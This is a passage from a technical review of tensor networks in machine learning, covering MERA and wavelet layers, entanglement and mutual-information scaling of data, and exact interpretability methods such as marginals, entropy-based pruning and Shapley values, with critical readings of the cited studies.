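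The limit of 9 values per bond probably explains much of the tree's difficulty. The sum of four numbers has nine possible values, from −4 to 4, so it fits in one bond. The sum of eight has seventeen, so the tree has to merge some of them. A disentangler could replace a 1 and a −1 on either side of a border with two zeros, which keeps the total the same and makes the partial sums smaller. Evenbly reports the error rates but doesn't analyse the learned tables, so it is unclear whether the network learned to do this. MERA also had more parameters and more sweeps than the tree, but the gap of 13 percentage points on unseen strings is still the clearest evidence so far that disentanglers can help a classifier. Evenbly left images and other real data for later work.

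### Layers taken from wavelets

The layers that Reyes and Stoudenmire fixed in advance are also MERA layers, and their weights come from signal processing. A wavelet transform splits a signal into a smooth part with half as many values and a remainder that contains the detail. The simplest one, the Haar transform, computes the smooth part by adding each pair of neighbours and dividing by √2. A tree can do this because the pairs don't overlap. The Daubechies-4 transform instead takes a weighted sum of four neighbouring values, then moves forward two values and repeats. Successive groups of four therefore overlap, which requires links between branches.

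In *Entanglement renormalization and wavelets*, Evenbly and White (2016) showed that the Daubechies-4 transform has exactly the structure of a MERA with the same tensors in every layer. They used this to construct a MERA for a system of free particles in closed form, without numerical optimisation.

Reyes and Stoudenmire applied the construction to data. With the feature map (1, x), we can follow a term of Φ(x) that contains a single xᵢ through a layer. The disentangler acts on two neighbouring sites and contains a rotation by an angle θ_U, which keeps part of the value at its site and moves the rest to the other. The isometry then combines two sites from different disentanglers, with weights cos θ_V and sin θ_V. The table below gives the resulting formulas for four neighbouring inputs.

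| Input | Weight in the MERA layer | Daubechies-4 | θ_U = +π/6 | θ_U = −π/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −sin θ_U cos θ_V | 0.483 | −0.483 | 0.483 |
| x₂ | cos θ_U cos θ_V | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| x₃ | cos θ_U sin θ_V | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| x₄ | sin θ_U sin θ_V | −0.129 | 0.129 | −0.129 |

Both numerical columns on the right use θ_V = π/12. Reyes and Stoudenmire print θ_U = +π/6, but in their own formulas this gives the outer two weights the wrong sign. The correct value is −π/6, which is also the angle in Evenbly and White's circuit. For a constant signal of 1, the correct weights give 1.414, while the weights from the printed angle give 0.707. The printed sign may be a typo that isn't in the code.

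Reyes and Stoudenmire accepted deviations from the wavelet formula. These arise when a product of values puts a nonzero entry on both legs of the same isometry, because the isometry maps that term to zero.

They also had to limit the growth described above, because their disentanglers turn each recording's product vector into a more complicated one. They treated the vector as a chain with bond dimension 1, applied each layer's tensors one at a time, and used a truncated singular value decomposition after each step to keep the bonds small. This makes the coarse-graining approximate, though they describe the approximation as very accurate.

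### Training from coarse to fine

Reyes and Stoudenmire trained the chain on top of the fixed layers by sweeping along it, much as Stoudenmire and Schwab had done. They could then move the trained weights to a finer scale. If M is the top MERA layer, then

f(x) = W · (M Φ(x)) = (Mᵀ W) · Φ(x),

so the weights MᵀW give the same output on the finer data as W gave on the coarse data. In practice, they applied the transposed isometries, which doubled the number of sites, and then the transposed disentanglers. Singular value decompositions turned the result back into a chain. Training could then continue with twice as many inputs, from a starting point that was already as good as the coarse model. An ordinary neural network has nonlinear functions between its layers, so nobody can move its weights downwards in this way.

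The first test was to distinguish ten-second recordings made on a bus from ones made on a beach, with 234 training clips of each. Each clip has 441,000 samples, which Reyes and Stoudenmire padded to 2¹⁹. Before applying the MERA layers, they shortened the clips with 12 or 14 Haar steps, leaving 128 or 32 values. Twelve steps combine 4,096 samples, about a tenth of a second of sound, into one value. That removes most of what a listener would hear, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method handles audio.

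Accuracy fell as the number of Daubechies-4 layers increased, though the paper plots the accuracies without listing them. Training at a coarser scale first and then transferring the weights to the finer scale gave better results than starting there with random weights, for the same number of sweeps at the finer scale. The gap between training and test accuracy was smaller with 14 Haar steps than with 12, so heavier coarse-graining reduced overfitting, though it also discarded useful information.

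The second test used daily temperatures at the Fisher River from 1988 to 1991. The model received a block of consecutive days and predicted the next one, and Reyes and Stoudenmire measured the average absolute error on blocks from the last two years, the same years they used for fitting. As before, the predictions got worse with each added wavelet layer, and starting from a coarser model helped. They concluded that the layers had removed correlations needed for the task, and suggested starting with too many layers and then refining until the accuracy stops improving. They also proposed training the MERA layers, but did not try it.

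### Learned disentanglers in larger models

Hallam, Grant and colleagues (2017), in *Compact Neural Networks Based on the Multiscale Entanglement Renormalization Ansatz*, trained disentanglers as part of an ordinary neural network for photographs. They kept the network's initial convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters over the image. They replaced the two large fully connected layers that follow, in which every input has a separate weight to every output. To do this, they treated the 4,096 inputs as a tensor with twelve indices of two values each. The intractable contraction doesn't arise here, because 4,096 numbers are few enough to store in full.

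| Replaced layers | Parameters, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 17,040,000 | 88.9% | 61.8% |
| Fully connected, very narrow | 21,440 | 86.5% | 53.4% |
| Tensor train | 1,312 | 87.9% | 57.9% |
| MERA | 1,192 | 88.5% | 58.4% |

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, the MERA version was 0.4 percentage points less accurate, with about 14,000 times fewer parameters in these layers. The parameter counts include the network's final layer, whose 64 × 10 weights make up more than half of the 1,192. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell by 3.4 points. The convolutional layers still had almost 300,000 parameters and probably accounted for much of the accuracy, since the network with the very narrow layers reached 86.5 per cent. MERA beat the tensor train by about half a point on both datasets, but Hallam and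 colleagues did not test a tree of the same size, so their results can't show what the disentanglers contributed. The scales in this MERA also don't correspond to scales in the image. Its twelve indices are the binary digits of an input's position in a list, so neighbouring indices don't represent neighbouring pixels.

Kong, Liu and Henao (2021), in *Quantum Tensor Network in Machine Learning*, applied a two-dimensional MERA directly to pixels. Its disentanglers have four inputs and four outputs, and its isometries merge four indices into one. On MNIST it reached 90.3 per cent, well below the trees and chains described earlier and the 98.3 per cent of a convolutional network. Kong and colleagues were mainly interested in finding tiny objects in large images. In finding a digit 3 among distracting patches, MERA scored 78.4 per cent on images of 64 × 64 pixels and the convolutional network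 76.0 per cent. At 128 × 128 pixels, MERA scored 71.4 per cent and the convolutional network 73.9 per cent. On lung scans with small lesions, MERA reached 76.0 per cent and the convolutional network 78.0 per cent. The differences on the tiny-object tasks are small and reported without error bars. Whether training converged depended on the learning rate and the spread of the initial weights. The paper does not report the bond dimension, so it is hard to tell how the contraction stayed computationally manageable.

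More recently, Gurkanli and Spannowsky (2026) tried to isolate the effect of disentanglers in *Quantum-Inspired Tensor Network Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection*. They trained a MERA-like network to compress and reconstruct ordinary particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, and used a large reconstruction error as a sign of an unusual jet. The probability that an unusual jet had a larger error than an ordinary one was 0.800 with learned disentanglers and 0.792 with disentanglers fixed to do nothing, a difference within the variation between runs.

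This result gives almost no evidence about MERA, because the disentanglers in this network act on the same pair that the next tensor merges. Gurkanli and Spannowsky point out that this departs from the standard design, where disentanglers act across the border between pairs. There is no nonlinear function between the two steps, so each disentangler and the merging matrix after it multiply into a single matrix of the same size as the merging matrix. Apart from the effect of the training penalties, the tree could have learned that matrix without disentanglers, even though it has 1,781 parameters and the version with disentanglers has 5,021.

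## Which kinds of data suit a chain, a tree or MERA?

If we cut a tensor network in two, the two sides can depend on each other only through the bonds that cross the cut. A network with small bonds therefore suits a tensor only if the dependence across every cut is weak enough. Physicists measure that dependence by rank and entanglement entropy, and choose a network according to how fast the entropy grows with the size of a block. The same measures apply in machine learning, but they can differ greatly between the tensor that describes the data and the tensor that classifies them.

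### Rank and entropy across a cut

Divide the inputs into two groups, A and B, and arrange W as a matrix with a row for every combination of A's indices and a column for every combination of B's. The rank of this matrix is the smallest r for which

f(x) = g₁(x_A) h₁(x_B) + … + g_r(x_A) h_r(x_B).

If one bond of dimension m joins A to B, each value of its index supplies one term, so r is at most m. If n such bonds cross the cut, r is at most mⁿ.

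Take eight inputs with the feature map (1, x), and cut after the fourth. The function

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈ = (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄) · 1 + 1 · (x₅x₆ + x₇x₈)

has rank 2, however many pairs we add on either side. In x₁x₅ + x₂x₆ + x₃x₇ + x₄x₈, every term has one factor on each side and no two terms combine, so the rank is 4. With N inputs it is N/2, or 392 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. But if we reorder the inputs as 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4, 8, the function takes the same form as the one with adjacent pairs, and the difference disappears.

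Rank counts every term equally, however small. Entanglement entropy weights the terms by the singular values σₐ of the same matrix:

S = −Σ pₐ ln pₐ, where pₐ = σₐ² / Σ σ².

The entropy S is zero for rank 1 and reaches its maximum, ln r, when all r singular values are equal. They are equal in both examples, so the entropies across the middle are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A matrix with one large singular value and a thousand tiny ones has a high rank but an entropy near zero, and truncating it causes little error.

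Because r is at most mⁿ, the entropy is at most n ln m. A single bond must therefore have a dimension of at least 22,000 to carry 10 nats, and each additional nat multiplies that minimum by about 2.7.

### How entropy can grow with block size

The shape of a network determines how many bonds surround a block of L neighbouring inputs.

| Network | Bonds around the block | Largest possible entropy |
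|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 2 ln m |
| Tree, block is exactly one branch | 1 | ln m |
| Tree, block straddles branches | up to a multiple of log L | grows as log L |
| MERA | a few in each of about log₂ L layers | grows as log L |
| Two-dimensional grid, L × L patch | 4L | 4L ln m |

In a tree, a block of sites that straddles branches is made up of smaller branches of different sizes, each with its own bond. In MERA, disentanglers act across both ends of the block at every layer until the block has shrunk to a few sites, so entanglement can grow logarithmically with block length wherever the block lies.

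As Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues explain in *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data* (2021), these limits match different physical systems. In one-dimensional systems with short correlations, the entropy of the lowest-energy state stops growing with L, which suits a chain. At critical points, the entropy grows as log L, which suits a tree or MERA. For a random tensor, the entropy grows in proportion to the number of inputs in the block (a volume law), so every network in the table would need exponentially large bonds.

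Images are also hard to model with a chain. Suppose dependence follows a boundary law, so that each pixel along a cut contributes 0.5 nats. A horizontal cut through a 28-pixel-wide image then carries 14 nats. A chain that runs through the image row by row has only one bond across that cut, and this bond would need about 1.2 million values. A grid of tensors, known as projected entangled pair states (PEPS), has 28 bonds across the same cut, so each can be small, but contracting a large grid exactly is intractable.

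### Dependence in images and text

Researchers compare data with these limits by measuring mutual information, the average amount that seeing one part of an example reveals about the rest. Convy, Huggins and colleagues (2021) connected it to tensor networks in *Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning*. They sort each pixel's brightness into bins, encode the bins as one-hot vectors, and let W contain the square root of every image's probability. The entropy of W across any cut is then at least the mutual information between the two sides. The proof requires feature vectors that are identical or at right angles, so it excludes the map (1, x), and it doesn't cover regression.

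They estimated the mutual information between a central square of side L and the pixels around it. To do this, they trained a neural network to distinguish real images from composites that joined the centre of one image to the surroundings of another, and used its average log-odds on real images as the estimate. On 700,000 small greyscale photographs from the Tiny Images collection, the estimate rose roughly in proportion to L up to about 18 pixels, as a boundary law predicts. The MNIST curve did not clearly fit any law.

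The estimated amounts are less reliable than the shapes of the curves. Convy and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels, which captures only pairwise dependence, and it gave values about five times higher. One common kind of estimator cannot return more than roughly the logarithm of the number of samples, so they estimated that it would need about 10²¹ images for Tiny Images and 10⁸ for MNIST, which correspond to about 48 and 18 nats. If 48 nats is right, a tree with the central patch as one branch would need about 10²¹ values on that branch's bond to model the finely binned photographs faithfully.

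Lu and colleagues also cut images horizontally. Under a boundary law, the mutual information between the two parts should level off once both are large enough. It did for MNIST, after they randomly shifted the digits to offset the blank margins. It never levelled off for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which would mean that even a grid needs larger bonds as images grow. But the images are only 28 or 32 pixels across, so it is hard to tell a different law from an edge effect.

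For text, much of the discussion began with correlations between single characters. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, reported that the mutual information between two characters falls as a power of the distance between them. Markov models, which predict each character from a fixed number of preceding ones, can't reproduce this. Nor can a chain with the same tensors throughout, because influence over a distance d passes through d tensors and typically shrinks by some factor λ at each. In a tree, the path between the two characters has only about 2 log₂ d steps, and

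λ^(2 log₂ d) = d^(2 log₂ λ),

which is a power law. With λ = 0.7 and d = 100, the chain leaves about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the influence and the tree about 0.009.

The evidence for modeling language with trees is mixed. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reproduced the power law on Lin and Tegmark's Wikipedia data but questioned whether it holds for ordinary natural-language text. Lu and colleagues instead measured the dependence between whole passages, using sequences of 50 to 200 words from Wikipedia articles. The mutual information between the first L words and the rest grew as L^0.82 for small L, close to a volume law and much faster than the logarithm that a tree or MERA allows. If that trend continued, doubling L would raise the bond dimension a chain needs from 100 to about 3,400.

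Lu and colleagues used a toy model to show how both findings could be true. Each word is perfectly correlated with exactly one partner, and the probability that the partner is d words away is proportional to d^(−α). Correlations between single words then follow a power law for any α. The mutual information across a cut depends on how many pairs straddle it, as the rank did in the example with eight inputs. It grows as L^(2−α) for α between 1 and 2, which matches the measured exponent when α = 1.18, and logarithmically when α = 2. A power law in the correlations between characters is therefore not enough evidence that a tree will fit.

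### Widths and correlations in a convolutional network

Levine, Yakira and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement*, counted bonds in the same way to decide how wide each layer of a network should be. They analysed convolutional arithmetic circuits, which apply linear filters and then multiply neighbouring values, whereas an ordinary convolutional network follows its filters with a nonlinear function and takes the largest value. Such a circuit is a tree tensor network, and the number of channels in each layer is that layer's bond dimension. They proved that the rank across any division of the inputs into two groups is at most the smallest product of bond dimensions along any cut that separates the groups. If all the channel numbers are powers of the same integer, almost every choice of weights reaches this limit.

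In a tree with 16 inputs, four features per input and four channels in every layer, cutting one bond at the top separates the left half from the right, so the rank for that split is at most 4. Separating odd from even positions requires cutting bonds in the lowest layers all along the tree, and the rank can reach 4⁴ = 256. Extra channels near the input therefore help the network relate neighbouring pixels, while extra channels near the top help it relate opposite sides of the image.

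Levine and colleagues tested the prediction on ordinary convolutional networks, which the theorem does not cover. They placed MNIST digits at random positions in 64 × 64 images, shrunk to 8 × 8 in one task and enlarged to 32 × 32 in the other. Networks with wide lower layers did better on the small digits, and networks with wide upper layers and the same number of parameters did better on the large ones. The gap narrowed as both networks grew. The theory concerns what a network can represent, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find a good solution.

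### When labelled data suit a tree

Levine and colleagues left open how to find out which correlations a dataset requires. Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, answered this for a binary tree and two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. They define a data tensor, the average of each example's feature vector multiplied by its label:

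𝒟 = E[y Φ(x)].

Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), and requires the feature vectors and W to have length at most 1. This keeps y f(x) from exceeding 1, so the loss is 1 − y f(x) and its average is 1 − 𝒟 · W. The best W points in the same direction as 𝒟, so the question is how closely a tree can approximate 𝒟.

The answer depends on the entropy of 𝒟 between each branch and the rest of the tree. Let ε be the distance between 𝒟 and the tree's best approximation, with both scaled to length 1. If the entropy at any branch exceeds

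ln m + 2ε ln K + 2√(2ε),

where K is the largest rank possible at that cut, the tree cannot come within ε. If the entropy at every branch is at most ε² ln m / (8N − 12), it can.

The thresholds for failure and success are far apart, although Alexander and colleagues summarise the result as an "if and only if" condition. For 2,048 inputs with two features each, m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the tree is guaranteed to fail if the entropy across the middle is above about 150 nats, and to succeed if every entropy is below about 0.000004. Between those values, entropy alone does not determine whether the tree works. Alexander and colleagues also prove that entropies of around ln m are acceptable if the singular values after the first m are small.

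### The data and the classifier have different entropies

A simple classifier can be perfectly accurate on data with strong internal dependence. Suppose an image has eight black-and-white pixels, with x₁ = x₅, x₂ = x₆, x₃ = x₇ and x₄ = x₈, and the 16 possible images are equally common. With one-hot features, the tensor of square-rooted probabilities has 16 equal singular values across the cut between pixels 4 and 5, so its entropy there is ln 16 ≈ 2.77. If the label is the colour of pixel 1, the data tensor 𝒟 has the same entropy, because the labels only change the signs of its entries. By Alexander and colleagues' condition, a tree with m = 2 can't come within 0.1 of 𝒟. Yet a classifier that reads only pixel 1 is always right, and its weights have rank 1 and entropy zero. This is possible because Alexander and colleagues' loss is lower when outputs on common images are large, whereas accuracy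 depends only on the sign of the output.

Conversely, if the eight pixels are independent coin flips, the mutual information is zero across every cut, but a model that computes x₁x₅ + x₂x₆ + x₃x₇ + x₄x₈ still needs rank 4.

Mutual information in images therefore limits networks that model the images themselves, but it is a much weaker guide to networks that only label them. The chain that Stoudenmire and Schwab trained on shrunken MNIST digits misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of them, although any one bond can carry at most ln 120 ≈ 4.8 nats of entropy. The entropy a classifier uses has to be computed from its trained weights.

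### The order of the inputs

Shuffling the inputs can make simple data look complicated, because every cut depends on which inputs are neighbours. Convy and colleagues tested this on an artificial grid of variables, each directly linked only to its four nearest neighbours. After they moved the variables to random positions, the mutual information of a small patch grew with its area instead of its perimeter.

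Alexander and colleagues shuffled recordings of spoken words in the same way. As they swapped more positions, the entropy of the data tensor rose and the accuracy of three kinds of neural network fell. They then tried to undo a complete shuffle without knowing the original order. Minimising the entropy would take too much computation, so their algorithm splits the inputs into halves with as little correlation between them as possible, then keeps splitting each half in the same way until it reaches single inputs.

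| Order of the inputs | Convolutional network | S4 (recurrent network) | Local attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.8% | 69.6% | 48.1% |
| Shuffled | 5.5% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| Rearranged by the algorithm | 18.0% | 30.1% | 12.9% |

The algorithm recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Alexander and colleagues suspect that shuffling also destroys regularities outside their theory, such as a sound meaning the same thing wherever it occurs in a recording. If so, entropy explains only some of the drop.

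Order also matters when a tensor network compresses a single picture, as Allegra (2026) found in *Tensor network methods for quantum-inspired image processing and classical optics*. The tensor contains one 2,048 × 2,048-pixel photograph, and most of its indices are binary digits of a pixel's position. The table gives the compression ratio at three levels of mean squared error. A ratio below 1 means the network takes up more space than the picture.

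| Network and ordering | Error 10⁻³ | Error 10⁻⁴ | Error 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, random path through the pixels | 270 | 1.46 | 0.48 |
| Chain, back and forth along the rows | 320 | 2.24 | 0.46 |
| Chain, Hilbert curve (keeps nearby pixels close together) | 330 | 4.1 | 0.64 |
| Chain, digits of row and column | 352 | 4.2 | 0.72 |
| Tree, digits of row and column | 370 | 10.2 | 2.3 |

At the coarsest precision, the tree is only 5 per cent better than the best chain. Its larger lead at high precision is largely due to noise, which has no structure to compress and so makes the bonds grow to their maximum size. With full bonds, a chain stores 8/3 numbers per pixel, while a tree stores about one. The compression ratio grew similarly with image size for both networks, so the tree showed no scaling advantage on this one photograph.

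## What can be computed exactly from a trained tensor network?

Researchers can compute several quantities exactly from the weights of a trained chain. These include the entropy across a cut, the probability that the model gives to any value of a feature, how that probability changes when they fix another feature, and how much each feature contributes to a prediction. For an ordinary neural network, they usually have to estimate such quantities by sampling or with a second model.

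In *Tensor networks for interpretable and efficient quantum-inspired machine learning*, Ran and Su (2023) call these methods "white-box" and base the claim on quantum information theory and many-body physics. Valverde and colleagues reason that a tensor network has the form of an explicit quantum state, so the quantities physicists extract from such states can also be extracted from the trained model. Whether this is practical depends on the shape of the network. The results are also exact only for the model, so if it fits the data badly, its marginals and entropies describe the badly fitted model rather than the data.

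### Marginals, conditionals and samples

A chain can represent a probability distribution if we square its output T(x) and divide by the sum over all inputs:

p(x) = T(x)² / Z, where Z = Σ T(x)².

This is the Born rule of quantum mechanics, and squaring prevents negative probabilities even when the tensors contain negative numbers. For 784 black-and-white pixels, Z is a sum of 2^784 terms. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chain avoids enumerating them by contracting each tensor with its own copy, one variable at a time.

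Take three bits and a chain with bond dimension 2, so that T(x) = G₁(x₁) G₂(x₂) G₃(x₃), with

- G₁(0) = (1, 0) and G₁(1) = (1, 1), which are row vectors;
- G₂(0) = the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and G₂(1) = the matrix that swaps the two entries of a vector;
- G₃(0) = (1, 0)ᵀ and G₃(1) = (0, 1)ᵀ, which are column vectors.

Multiplying out gives T = 0 for the strings 001 and 010 and T = 1 for the other six. In words, the last two bits must agree if the first is 0 and are free if it is 1. To find the marginal distribution of x₁ without listing the strings, start at the right-hand end and sum out one bit at a time:

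R₃ = Σ G₃(x₃) G₃(x₃)ᵀ = I

R₂ = Σ G₂(x₂) R₃ G₂(x₂)ᵀ = 2I

The weight of each value of x₁ is then G₁(x₁) R₂ G₁(x₁)ᵀ, which is 2 for x₁ = 0 and 4 for x₁ = 1. The two weights add up to Z = 6, so the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3.

To compute a conditional probability, we keep only the matrix for each known value instead of summing. If x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, the weights for x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 become 0 and 1, so x₁ must be 1. To draw a sample, we pick x₁ from its marginal, fix it, compute the distribution of x₂ given that value, and continue along the chain. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, x₃ must be 1. Each sample is independent of the previous one.

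For the 784-pixel chain with bond dimension 20, computing Z takes about 25 million multiplications. The same method works for a tree, where the sums run from the leaves to the top. In MERA, only the marginals of a few neighbouring variables can be computed efficiently. In large grids with loops, none of these sums is tractable in general.

### Cyber-attacks as improbable events

*Tensor Networks for Explainable Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Aizpurua and Orús, 2024) uses these calculations to explain security alerts. The company CounterCraft supplied five days of computer logs with 674,704 events, of which 1,007 belonged to reported attacks. Aizpurua and Orús kept the events in chronological order and trained a chain to give high probability to the 70 per cent used as training data. The system flags any event whose probability is below a threshold. It needs no labels, though Aizpurua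 and Orús used the known attacks to tune the threshold.

On average, the chain flagged 83.5 per cent of the attack events and 1.39 per cent of the harmless ones, and it caught at least some of every type of attack. The false-positive rate fell as the bond dimension grew. Aizpurua and Orús conclude that the chain rivals autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct normal data, and GANs, which learn to generate realistic data. They describe its false-positive rate as comparable to that of autoencoders but give no rates for either kind of model in the text.

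They also report a precision (the share of flagged events that were attacks) of 92.3 per cent, which does not fit the other figures. Applied to the whole dataset, the two rates give about 840 correct alerts and 9,400 false ones, a precision of about 8 per cent.

The chain's probabilities show relations between features. One feature has the value 0 with probability 0.54, which rises to 0.78 when another feature is fixed at 0. The value of feature 2 has an average probability of 0.87 for harmless events and 0.03 for attack events, so this feature seems to help separate the two. These numbers are exact for the trained chain. But the paper identifies features only by number, so a reader can't judge whether the relations make sense. Aizpurua and Orús also did not test the explanations with security analysts or on attacks with a known cause.

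Their explanation of individual alerts also uses the wrong quantity. They measure how unusual an event is by multiplying the marginal probabilities of its feature values. In the three-bit example, the string 010 has probability zero, but its bits have marginal probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, with a product of 1/12. The permitted string 000 has the same product. An event can therefore be impossible under the model even if none of its feature values is unusual on its own. The chain can supply the conditional probabilities that would reveal this.

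Two further quantities, marginals and mutual information, need care. Aizpurua and Orús compared the chain's marginal for one feature with the frequencies in the data and found them similar but not equal, which they attribute to correlations between features. Correlations alone cannot cause such a gap, because summing a joint distribution over the other features gives the plain frequencies however correlated the features are. More likely, the chain does not fit the data perfectly. They also treat the mutual information of two features as interchangeable with a formula based on von Neumann entropies, the quantum version of the same idea. Both can be computed exactly, but they can give different values. For two bits that always agree and are equally often 0 and 1, ordinary mutual information is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the quantum formula gives 1.39.

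### Entropy as a guide to removing features

*Quantum-inspired event reconstruction with Tensor Networks* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2021) uses entropy to decide which inputs a classifier does not need. The classifier distinguishes simulated jets produced by top quarks from the far more common jets produced by lighter quarks and gluons. Araz and Spannowsky used 1.2 million jets for training and 400,000 each for validation and testing. They turned each jet into an image of 10 × 10 pixels and ran a chain of tensors through it along an S-shaped path. The chain's area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks one class above the other, was within 0.62 per cent of a small convolutional network's.

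Araz and Spannowsky then computed the entropy at every bond. It changed near the centre of the image but stayed nearly constant over stretches of about ten pixels, mostly near the edges, where there is little energy. They reasoned that pixels add little information where the entropy barely changes, so they grouped consecutive pixels whose entropies differed by less than a chosen amount and kept only the pixel with the highest entropy in each group. They also dropped small singular values inside the chain.

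| Version of the chain | Pixels | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 390,500 |
| Singular values below 0.003 dropped | 100 | 91,690 |
| The same, and pixels grouped by entropy | 54 | 43,410 |
| The same, after 50 more rounds of training | 54 | 34,160 |

After retraining, the smallest version had about 9 per cent of the original's parameters and classified almost as well. This tests the selected features in practice, but Araz and Spannowsky did not compare them with pixels chosen at random or by brightness. Because so many pixels in these images are nearly empty, a simpler rule might have done as well.

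The entropies are exact, but the rule for using them is a heuristic, because a constant entropy across several bonds doesn't mean that the inputs between them are irrelevant. Suppose that the inputs are 100 random bits, the label is their parity, and the chain has one output for "even" and one for "odd". The entropy is then ln 2 at every bond, so the rule would keep a single bit, but a classifier needs all 100 bits to do better than chance.

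The pattern also depended on how Araz and Spannowsky trained the chain. They compared Stoudenmire and Schwab's sweeping algorithm with gradient descent on all the tensors at once, and the two methods reached similar accuracy. With sweeping, the entropy peaked where most of the energy was, and many pairs of pixels were almost perfectly correlated in the model. Gradient descent gave higher entropy and weaker correlations. Araz and Spannowsky consider the chain trained by sweeping more interpretable. However, an entropy map describes one trained model, and another model with similar accuracy can have a different map.

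Correlations between two sites can also be computed exactly and used for pruning. Two inputs that are perfectly correlated in the model are candidates for merging. Araz and Spannowsky credit this use to an earlier collider study by Trenti, Felser and colleagues (2020), who used correlations and entropy to shrink a tree tensor network for jets from bottom quarks. Both quantities can be computed exactly for trees too.

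### Comparing sensitivities with known coefficients

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues ran a test with a known answer. They started from LORIS, a public model on a US government website that predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy. LORIS is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, so anyone can see how much each feature counts. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the same task, with data from 964 patients, and converted it into a chain.

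The conversion algorithm needs only the original model's outputs. It evaluates the model on combinations of values from a small set of patients (50 in this case) and builds the tensors by low-rank decomposition. The resulting chain had 21 input tensors, one output tensor and a bond dimension of 2. A feature's sensitivity was the change in the predicted score when that feature increased by one unit, with all the other features summed out.

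The chain's sensitivities matched the regression coefficients almost perfectly after they scaled both to the same maximum. The marginals are exact for the chain, but the chain only approximates the regression, because they rounded the regression's outputs to six levels before converting it. The test is also easy because each feature has a single effect that does not depend on the others. When they converted a small neural network the same way, the sensitivities had a similar pattern but different sizes, and there were no true coefficients to compare them with.

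They also fixed the cancer type, which gives a smaller chain for each type without retraining, and found that the sensitivities differed between types. For pancreatic cancer, all the sensitivities were small because none of the pancreatic patients in the training data had responded, so the model predicts a low probability whatever the other features are. The original regression has the same coefficients for every type, so the differences must come from the curve that turns its total into a probability, which is flat near 0 and 1, or from errors in the conversion. They are not evidence that the regression had learned separate rules for each cancer. The study did not test whether doctors find the sensitivities useful.

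### Shapley values

A marginal describes the model's behaviour on average, whereas a Shapley value describes one prediction. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the features are the players, and the widely used SHAP method divides a prediction among them. Let V(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep their values from the input and the rest take random values from a background distribution. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

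φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ),

where S runs over all sets that do not contain i. The factor in square brackets makes this the average effect of adding feature i over all possible orders in which one can add the features.

For f = x₁x₂, with both input bits equal to 1 and fair coin flips as the background, the average output is 1/4 if neither bit is fixed, 1/2 if one is, and 1 if both are. Fixing the first bit therefore raises the average output by 1/4 if it is fixed first and by 1/2 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 3/8. The second bit's Shapley value is also 3/8, and the two values plus the baseline of 1/4 add up to the output of 1.

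With 30 features, each Shapley value is a sum over about 537 million sets, so people usually estimate it from a sample. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, found a way to write the entire calculation as one tensor network. It has three parts:

1. The model and the background distribution, each written as a tensor network.
2. A small switch for every feature. Depending on a binary index, it passes on either the value from the input or a value from the background. The binary indices together specify S.
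3. A chain that supplies the factor in square brackets. The factor depends only on the size of S, so this chain mainly has to keep count as it moves along, and a bond dimension of n² is enough.

Contracting all the tensors gives the exact Shapley values of the model's output. But Marzouk and colleagues also prove that computing these values is #P-hard for tensor networks of arbitrary shape. Such problems include counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which is generally considered harder than finding one. A network with loops can encode such a formula, so a method that was efficient for every shape could also count the solutions efficiently.

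If the model and the background distribution are both chains, all the parts combine into a single chain, and the time needed grows only polynomially. The calculation also runs well in parallel. Processors can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, so that a chain with 1,024 tensors takes ten rounds. Marzouk and colleagues prove that with enough processors, the time grows as the square of the logarithm of the number of features. (In complexity theory, the problem is in the class NC².)

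Polynomial time can still mean a lot of computation. With 30 features and a bond dimension of 10 for both the model and the background, the combined bond has 900 × 10 × 10 = 90,000 values. A full 90,000 × 90,000 matrix has 8.1 billion entries, though many of them are zero. The main text reports no running times. The theorem requires inputs with a finite number of possible values, and it covers only the chain's direct outputs, not probabilities computed from them by a softmax or similar function.

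Marzouk and colleagues extend the result to models that they can convert into chains, including decision trees, ensembles of decision trees, linear models and linear recurrent networks. Efficient exact methods already existed for several of these, but the new result also allows parallel computation and background distributions in which features can depend on one another. One nonlinear function is enough to make the problem intractable, as earlier work had shown for a single neuron with a sigmoid output (a logistic regression).

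For binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, the difficulty of computing exact Shapley values depends on the width of the layers. The problem is hard even with a single hidden layer, but it takes polynomial time if the width is fixed. This is because the network can be converted into a chain in a number of steps proportional to R^W times a polynomial, where W is the width and R is the largest number of inputs that must agree before a neuron switches on. With R = 10, the first factor is 1,000 for a width of 3 but 10²⁰ for a width of 20, so the method is practical only for very narrow networks.

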